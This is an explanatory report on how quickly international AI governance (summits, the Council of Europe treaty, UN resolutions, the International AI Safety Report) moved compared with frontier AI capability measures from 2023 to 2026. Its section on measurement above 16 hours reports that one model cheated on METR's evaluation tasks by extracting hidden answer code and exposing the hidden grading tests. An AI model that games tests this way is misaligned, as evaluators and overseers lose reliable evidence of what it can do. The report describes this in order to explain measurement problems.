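# How fast international AI governance has moved since 2023, compared with frontier AI capabilities

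## What is being timed, and from when

International AI governance is the joint work of governments on the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. It consists of summit declarations, company promises to governments, United Nations resolutions, a treaty, and a few public bodies that test AI models or report on them. Most of it dates from 2023 or later. Over the same period, AI companies kept making their best systems more capable, and critics often say that governance is falling behind. Checking that claim requires knowing how long each effort took, how far AI advanced in the meantime, and which day to count from.

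The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, adopted the text of a treaty on AI on 17 May 2024. The treaty was still not in force in October 2026, when the Dutch government's record of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, one ratification and no date of entry into force. During those 29 months, the leading developers replaced their frontier models every few months. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date, so the term covers different systems each year.

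The contrast is real, but it is between the slowest form of international agreement and a decision that a company can make alone. Other agreements on AI took months, but the parties promised much less.

### Four kinds of instrument

Since 2023, governments have relied on four kinds of instrument, listed here in rough order of increasing legal weight: declarations, company commitments, UN resolutions and treaties. Only treaties can oblige a state to do anything about AI.

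A declaration sets out views and intentions that states share. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word to show that they do not mean to create binding obligations. A declaration can still be a treaty, as the 1984 Joint Declaration of the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is. This depends on the parties' intention, and the wording is usually the best evidence of it. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union "affirm", "welcome", "encourage" and "resolve", and they promise to act on the risks of frontier AI "as appropriate". They set no penalties and no procedure for ratification. New Zealand joined almost a year later, in October 2024.

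Company commitments are promises made by the firms that build the models. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen of these firms agreed to a common list, which AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's policy on which risks it will test for, which levels of risk it will not accept and what it will do if a model reaches those levels. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. These commitments are far more exact than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, and an outsider can check on a given day whether a framework exists. But the text describes them as voluntary and contains no penalty for a company that publishes nothing,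 so it has no more legal force than a declaration.

States are also free to ignore a resolution of the UN General Assembly in most matters, since the Assembly makes recommendations to them, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. It has more power within the UN, where it approves the budget and may set up subsidiary bodies under Article 22 of the UN Charter. A resolution can therefore create an institution without waiting for any national parliament. The Assembly did this for AI on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which deals with a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The resolution was adopted without a vote, as most are, after informal negotiations among the members, so the adoption date is little guide to how long the work took.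 This resolution refers back to the Assembly's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology from September 2024, eleven months earlier.

Declarations, voluntary commitments and recommendations of this kind are called soft law. States or companies adopt them but are not legally required to keep them.

International lawyers use the definition of a treaty in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), which is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its name. A "convention", a "charter" and a "protocol" can therefore all be treaties. The parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, and that intention makes treaties slow.

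### How a treaty comes to bind

The process usually starts with a mandate, a decision by governments or an international body that negotiators should draft a text on a certain subject. When negotiations end, the participants adopt the text, which fixes its form and content. Under the Vienna Convention, adoption requires the consent of all the states that took part in the drafting, or a two-thirds vote if they meet at an international conference. When an international organisation has run the negotiations, one of its organs commonly adopts the text, as the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers did with the AI treaty.

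Adoption does not oblige any state to carry out the treaty's main provisions. States then sign the treaty, which newspapers tend to report as the moment countries "join". Signature alone expresses a state's consent to be bound if the negotiators have agreed that it is enough, as in many routine agreements between two countries. Large treaties normally require ratification as well. According to the UN Treaty Collection, signing a treaty subject to ratification confirms the text as authentic and shows that the state is willing to continue the treaty-making process, but does not establish its consent to be bound.

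Signing a treaty does have one legal consequence. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Gragl and Fitzmaurice, in *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* (2019), call this duty relatively vague and say the article does not settle when a state breaches it or what follows if it does. It would be difficult to accuse a government of breaching the duty if it signed an AI treaty and then did nothing about AI.

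Ratification is the formal act by which a state or organisation that has signed a treaty agrees to be bound by it. The interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to seek approval at home, often from a parliament, and to pass any laws it needs to comply with the treaty. For a treaty with many members, each government then deposits a document of ratification with a depositary, the organisation or state that keeps the records.

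A state that has ratified a treaty may have to wait for others to do so, because most large treaties enter into force only after a fixed number of ratifications, sometimes with further conditions. The Council of Europe's AI treaty requires five, at least three of them from the Council's member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the last necessary ratification arrived on 10 March, the waiting period would end on 10 June and the treaty would enter into force on 1 July.

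Once a treaty enters into force, the states that have ratified it must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. Unless the parties intend otherwise, the treaty does not cover acts that took place, or situations that ended, before it entered into force for the state concerned. The waiting period is therefore a gap in coverage, though states can shorten it by agreeing to apply the treaty provisionally.

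Long waits for treaties to take effect predate AI. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties opened for signature on 23 May 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980, more than ten years later. Britain ratified it in June 1971 and waited eight and a half years for it to take effect. One treaty cannot establish what is normal, but this example makes it hard to attribute a delay of two or three years to anything specific to AI.

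### Four dates for every case

A summit declaration and a treaty go through such different stages that comparing the total time each took is not very informative. Dating the same four milestones in every case makes a comparison possible.

Each interval runs from the day a government or other body publicly announced or mandated the effort to the day the participants adopted the declaration, commitment, resolution or treaty. For the first AI summit, the interval is 147 days. The UK government announced the summit on 7 June 2023 in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, and the participants adopted the agreed text on 1 November 2023, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

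The first output is the first usable thing that the instrument produced, such as a report, a test result or a published company policy. Anything that existed before the instrument is excluded. When sixteen companies made their commitments in Seoul in 2024, for example, some already had safety frameworks. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government's press release on the commitments, an OpenAI executive mentions the Preparedness Framework that the company had adopted in 2023. Counting that framework would credit the commitments with a policy they did not produce. The test is still lenient, because a report counts on the day it appears, whether or not any government acts on it.

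The date of legal effect is the day an obligation first became legally binding on someone. For a treaty, this is the day it entered into force. For soft law, the entry is left blank, which doesn't indicate failure if the participants never meant to create an obligation. The entry is also blank for a UN resolution that sets up a panel, because the panel's existence places no duty on a government or an AI company.

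The starting date is the most open to dispute of the four. In an invented case, a minister gives a speech on 1 March 2023 suggesting an international register of AI accidents. The minister's government announces negotiations on 1 March 2024, states adopt a text on 1 September 2024, and the register publishes its first figures on 1 March 2025. In this case, some measure of AI capability also doubles every six months.

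| Count from | Months to agreed text | Rise in capability | Months to first output | Rise in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speech | 18 | 8-fold | 24 | 16-fold |
| The announcement | 6 | 2-fold | 12 | 4-fold |

Under steady exponential growth, a modest disagreement about the start date becomes a large one about how much AI has improved. A critic of the register could say that AI became sixteen times more capable before the register published anything, and a defender who started counting later could say four times. Both would have the arithmetic right. A quantity with doubling time *d* grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over an interval *T*, so moving the start back by a further period *s* multiplies that factor by 2^(*s*/*d*). Here that is 2^(12/6), or four, whichever end date one picks.

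Anyone can look up the date of a public announcement or mandate, but counting from it tends to make summits look faster than they were. Diplomats may talk in private for months before a government announces a summit, whereas an international organisation often has to issue a formal mandate before its experts can start on a treaty, so the count tends to include more of a treaty's early work. The effect is small for the first AI summit. The British announcement mentions that the G7, a group of large advanced economies, had discussed a shared approach to AI in Hiroshima the month before, and counting from that discussion would add only a few weeks. Counting from the first discussions could add years for an effort with a long preparatory phase.

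### The actors

The summit hosts are the governments that convene and chair each meeting: the United Kingdom in 2023, the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026.

In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), governments described the AI institutes as public or government-backed bodies that research AI safety, test models and develop guidance. Britain opened the first, which it announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (UK government).

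The Council of Europe, founded in 1949, has 46 member states and is home to the European Convention on Human Rights. It is separate from the European Union, which has 27 members, and from the European Council, the EU institution in which representatives of those 27 states set the Union's general direction. The Council of Europe's *Member States* explains that all 27 EU countries also belong to the Council of Europe. The distinction matters for the AI treaty, which needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) reported that the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, which counts towards the five but not the three.

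The UN General Assembly brings together all 193 members of the United Nations, with one vote each.

### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 June 2023 | UK announcement of the first AI safety summit |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit; Bletchley Declaration (1 November) |
| 17 May 2024 | Adoption of the Council of Europe treaty on AI |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit; company commitments and statement of intent on AI institutes (21 May) |
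| 5 September 2024 | Opening of the Council of Europe treaty for signature, in Vilnius |
| 22 September 2024 | UN Global Digital Compact |
| November 2024 | First meeting of the network of AI institutes |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit |
| 26 August 2025 | UN resolution on the scientific panel and global dialogue |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit |
| 15 May 2026 | EU ratification of the Council of Europe treaty |
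| November 2026 | Paris Call |

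## How far frontier AI advanced between 2023 and 2026

The example of the accident register assumed a measure of AI capability that doubled every six months. Researchers have to construct such a measure from test results, usually from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which they score many models. A benchmark rarely stays useful for long. The best models fail almost everything on a new and difficult one, and once they get almost everything right, it no longer shows which of them is better.

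Two measures avoid this problem and go back to early 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. The 50% time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they take a human expert. The two show a fairly similar pace of progress until early 2026, when the tasks used to measure the time horizon started to become too easy for models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

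Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates the ECI from 41 benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests from the same set of results. Each model gets a number for ability, θ. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *b*, and a slope, *a*, which describes how steeply scores rise with ability. The expected score, in the form that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives for a related index of mathematics tests, is

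1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50% on it. The estimated abilities, difficulties and slopes are the ones that together best fit all the known scores.

A model does not have to be tested on every benchmark. Suppose, with invented numbers and a slope of 1 throughout, that model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and model B scores 88%. The formula then puts B's ability two units above A's. On a newer, harder benchmark, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, which puts C two units above B and four above A. Neither benchmark alone could have measured the distance between A and C well, since C would score 98% on the old one and A would score 2% on the new one, but B's scores on both link the two benchmarks. For the same reason, Epoch AI keeps old benchmarks in the index after the best models have mastered them.

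The resulting units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. The zero point has no significance, so a score of 165 does not mean that a model is "10% more capable" than GPT-5.

The table lists some of the models that set a record on release. The scores up to June 2026 are from Epoch AI, with a 90% range for each. The last two scores are from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

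| Release date | Model | Developer | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | fixed |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | fixed |
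| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| by 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 | – |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 | – |

On this scale, the frontier score hardly changed in the first fourteen months. GPT-4o scored 2.6 points more than GPT-4, which is well within the uncertainty of either score. Over the next thirty months, the frontier score rose by 45 points.

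Progress sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting non-reasoning models and another to the record-setting reasoning models. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. When o1-mini was released, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the older rate.

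The older line is based on only ten models and the newer on thirteen, so Epoch AI adds a 90% prediction interval, the range in which the next record-setting model should fall nine times out of ten. In early June 2023 this range was 118 to 132, a width equal to more than two years of progress at the older rate. By 9 June 2026 it had narrowed to between 159 and 167. A gap of two or three points between two models therefore means little, but the rise since 2024 is far too large to be noise.

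If the reasoning line continues to 12 November 2026, it reaches 168, with a band from about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, released three days before that date, is at the upper edge of that band. This could be the start of a faster trend or one unusually good model, and Bogaart and colleagues warn that it is a single data point. Epoch had also just changed its scoring method, though this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

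In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether the acceleration also appears in other measures. It analyzed the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each, from a single straight line to a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, and checked how well they predicted the results of later models. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other. On WeirdML V2 a single straight line did best, so there was no sign of acceleration.

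WeirdML V2 may be the exception because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained their models for. It also has only about a year of results from before the first reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. But the measures that did accelerate all lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Developers can therefore train models in these fields by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the successful ones are rewarded. Progress on work without checkable answers may have been slower.

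### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, starts from how long tasks take people. Its method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, has five steps:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite behind the figures below, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228.
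2. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where no reliable timing exists, METR uses an estimate.
3. It gives the AI model a set of software tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for cheating and mark any cheated run as a failure.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the probability of success for each task length.
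5. It finds the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same logistic form as the ECI curve. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(log *h* − log *t*))), where *k* sets the steepness. At *t* = *h* the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

"Time horizon" describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI system can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

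METR published these values, among others, when it introduced the 228-task suite:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
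| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |

METR corrected a measurement error in March 2026, so its later figures for the same models can differ slightly. Figures from different task suites can differ much more. For example, on the older suite, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. That is shorter than GPT-5's horizon in the table, although METR judged the newer model to be better.

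The choice of tasks also affects the measured speed of progress. For models from 2023 onward, METR calculates a doubling time of 131 days (range 107 to 161) on the newer suite, compared with 165 days on the older one. Counting only from 2024 shortens the doubling time on the newer suite to 89 days, while from 2019 to 2025 it was about seven months. The 131-day figure fits this comparison best because it covers the years in which the governance efforts took place.

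The ECI implies almost the same doubling time. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the index gains 5 points in about 130 days. The agreement is reassuring, but less so because both measures depend heavily on programming tasks.

### Measurement above 16 hours

METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires enough tasks that are too hard for the model. By 2026 it was running short of such tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies at or beyond the longest task lengths tested, and the results of a handful of tasks can shift the estimate by many hours.

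On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its time-horizon results with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, raised a further problem, because it cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would mark its work. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

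| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the choice of how to treat cheating shifts the estimate by about 600 days of progress. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

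METR has since relied more on other kinds of evidence. In observations dated 23 September 2026, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on a task in which the model has to speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was unsure about this.

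On 20 November METR published a larger update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. So there is no sign that progress stopped when the older measurements became unreliable, but exact horizons for models after spring 2026 deserve little trust.

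### Growth over an interval

With a real doubling time, the formula from the accident register example, 2^(days / doubling time), can be used to calculate how much capability grows during a negotiation. The Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024 and the Paris summit on 10 February 2025, 265 days later. At a doubling time of 130 days, 265 / 130 is about 2.04 doublings, and 2^2.04 is about 4.1. By this measure, the tasks that the best models could do became about four times as long between the two summits.

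Uncertainty in the doubling time has a larger effect on estimated growth over longer intervals. The next table uses METR's central estimate of 131 days and the two ends of its range.

| Interval | Doubling time 161 days | 131 days | 107 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.2-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 265 days | 3.1-fold | 4.1-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 1 year | 4.8-fold | 6.9-fold | 11-fold |
| 2 years | 23-fold | 48-fold | 113-fold |

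The formula gives a usable answer for an effort that lasts a few months. For one that lasts two years, the highest estimate is almost five times the lowest, so the result is useful mainly as an order of magnitude.

The formula also spreads progress evenly over time, but actual releases were uneven. During the same 265 days, the ECI record rose from 128.8 to 142.7. That is almost 14 points, about a full year's progress at the faster rate, because the first reasoning models appeared in between. Between the announcement of the first AI summit in June 2023 and the summit itself that November, no model beat GPT-4's ECI score, although the formula gives a doubling. The record on the two dates therefore reflects what developers had actually released, while the growth factor is the typical growth for an interval of that length.

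### Results on single tests

Some advances in 2026 were so large that they are visible on one test, without any index or fitted curve.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can explore interactive puzzle environments, work out how they behave, identify a goal from very little feedback and plan a route to it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By October, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% and 100%.

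The setup is the software that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. It accounts for a difference of 30 percentage points between the two scores. The lower score is fairer for comparing developers, while the higher one is closer to what a company could achieve with its own product. By either score, the test went from nearly impossible to mostly solved in eight months.

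AI progress in mathematics was about as fast. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems, some at research level. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, had predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026. In a review of forecasts that October, he recorded that models had reached 94% by September. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. FrontierMath therefore can't measure much further progress.

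The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. These tests are closer than mathematics problems to the risks that governments discuss at summits. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to compromise the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had never compromised that network. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models some extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to attack, so the result is a poor estimate of the danger to any particular firm, but it is good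 evidence of how much models improved in under eight months.

### Objections to the measures

Equal increases on these scales may not be equal gains in ability. Epoch AI designed the ECI so that a 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but it warns that other things people care about may not rise in step. The time horizon has a similar weakness. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

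This finding affects the comparison with governance. The horizon grew seventeenfold between March 2023 and February 2025, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and much of that growth was at short horizons, where extra minutes were easy to gain. The same growth factor therefore represents less progress in that period than in the later one. The finding does not lower the estimate of later progress.

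A model's rank also depends on how an index weights its tests. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own index, put GPT-6 Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1 in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On the ECI, GPT-6 Astra is above both, and Bogaart and colleagues give a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* points to a likely reason. In an earlier version of the scores, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. An index with more mathematics in it will therefore rank GPT-6 Astra higher. Such disagreements make it risky to say which of two rival models was ahead in a given month, but they are small compared with the 45 points that the ECI record gained from May 2024 to November 2026.

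Perfect scores are also hard to convert into estimates of ability, because a logistic curve approaches 100% without reaching it. A perfect score would imply infinite ability unless the statistician replaces it with a slightly lower one, and the estimate changes considerably depending on whether that is 99% or 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raises this problem with the method that Epoch adopted in November 2026. That method, described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), gives better-justified ranges of uncertainty, but perfect scores become more common as models improve, so the newest values in the ECI table are the least settled.

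A more serious objection is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check, while much human work does not. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In October 2026 Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described a trial of six models on 11 realistic tasks from Epoch's own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate the organisation's jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with the two models at the top of the ECI and found that neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

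These results limit what we can conclude from the growth factors. A fourfold rise in the time horizon doesn't make AI four times as useful or dangerous. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, so the rapid growth isn't limited to software, though the horizons differed greatly between fields. It also found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. The automatic check is still the relevant measure for some risks. For example, breaking into a computer network has a checkable outcome, and it is one of the capabilities governments most want to know about.

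Both measures date a model from its public release, but developers have it earlier. METR observed Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026 and published its observations on 9 November, so the model existed for at least 47 days before the public could read about it. The public record therefore always understates what the leading companies have.

The effect on growth over an interval is smaller. If developers always held their models back for the same time, the starting and finishing points would be too low by the same factor, so measured growth would be wrong only if the delay changed. If developers held their best models back 47 days longer at the end of an interval than at the beginning, true growth would be about 1.3 times measured growth, given a doubling time of 131 days. That error is smaller than the uncertainty in a year's growth that comes from uncertainty in the doubling time.

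## The Bletchley summit of 2023 and the International AI Safety Report

Governments agreed on the Bletchley Declaration 147 days after the first AI summit was announced, and no model set a new ECI record in that time. The summit's most lasting product is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people can manage them. The first version came out about eleven months after the summit was announced. Neither the Declaration nor the report created legal obligations.

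| Milestone | Date | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date: UK announcement | 7 June 2023 | – |
| Agreed text: Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 147 days |
| First output: interim scientific report | May 2024 | about 11 months |
| Legal effect | – | – |

### What the governments agreed

When the UK government announced the summit, it said that countries, companies and researchers would agree on safety measures for evaluating and monitoring the most serious risks of AI. The Bletchley Declaration is mostly a shared description of the problem, with a promise to study it further, and contains no such measures.

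In the text the UK government published, the participants were most concerned about general-purpose models at least as capable as the best at the time. They worried that people would deliberately misuse these models or fail to control them, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They accepted that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also agreed that companies building unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, for example by testing them.

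China and the United States agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, as did India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya. The UK government (2023) called it a world-first agreement. The summit's main diplomatic success was probably getting the two leading AI powers to describe the dangers in the same words.

The participants promised much less about what they would do. They set themselves the tasks of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing safety policies in their own countries. They added that these policies might differ with national circumstances, and that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024, the only future date in the text.

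The Declaration sets no capability level at which a developer must stop, and it gives no government the right to test a model before release. It provides no money, creates no permanent body, and does not mention military uses of AI.

A smaller group dealt with model testing the next day, in a separate statement. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list includes the United States but not China. The most practical subject was therefore handled in a document with narrower membership than the Declaration. This may have been necessary to include China in the Declaration, although the published texts do not explain the split.

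The 147 days are therefore a fair measure of how fast governments can agree that a problem exists, but they are little help in estimating how long governments would need to agree on limits for AI developers.

### From a mandate to a series of reports

On 2 November 2023, the countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. Britain appointed Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work, and promised to provide the secretariat. The report was to summarise existing research without making policy recommendations, and to come out before the next summit.

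That gave them little more than six months. They met the deadline with the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit opened on 21 May. In the foreword, Bengio (2024) called it only the beginning of a journey. The first full report followed on 29 January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article. The second was published on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Both full reports also came out just before summits, in Paris and New Delhi respectively.

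| Edition | Published | Experts | Time since the previous step | Rise in the ECI record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | about 6½ months (from the summit) | 2.6 points |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 96 | about 8½ months | 14 points |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | over 100 | 370 days | about 12 points |

The time from the mandate to the first full report was 454 days, and the second came 824 days after the mandate.

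Public models hardly improved on this index in the first interval, when GPT-4o set the only new record. In a progress report before the summit, quoted in the online essay *On the UK Summit*, the British government's AI taskforce had predicted that a few companies would finish training models in the first half of 2024 that could bring another significant jump. That prediction may still have been right, because developers finish training a model before they release it. But anyone who compared the models publicly available at the time of the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits would have had little reason to think that governments were falling behind.

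The interim report contained no agreed forecast either. Some of its experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, and others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The first reasoning models came out four months later and led to the much larger rise in the second interval.

### How the experts produce it

The report has a chair, a team of writers and several groups of reviewers. Governments take part mainly through the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members they nominate. The panel for the interim report had nominees from the EU, the UN and 30 countries, which were the 28 that had agreed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 plus Mexico and New Zealand. Some governments chose officials and others chose academics. The United States nominated Saif Khan of its Department of Commerce, and China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Organisation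 for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, joined the panel for the first full report.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the review of the second edition. More than 30 writers drafted the chapters, and outside specialists commented on the early drafts. The team then combined the chapters and sent the whole text to the panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to representatives of companies and civil society. The writers considered all the comments and incorporated those they thought appropriate.

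The panel gives only technical feedback, so a government can object to a passage but cannot block it. Each edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. This independence saves time because nobody has to negotiate the wording line by line. But it also means a government can ignore the findings without contradicting anything it has agreed to.

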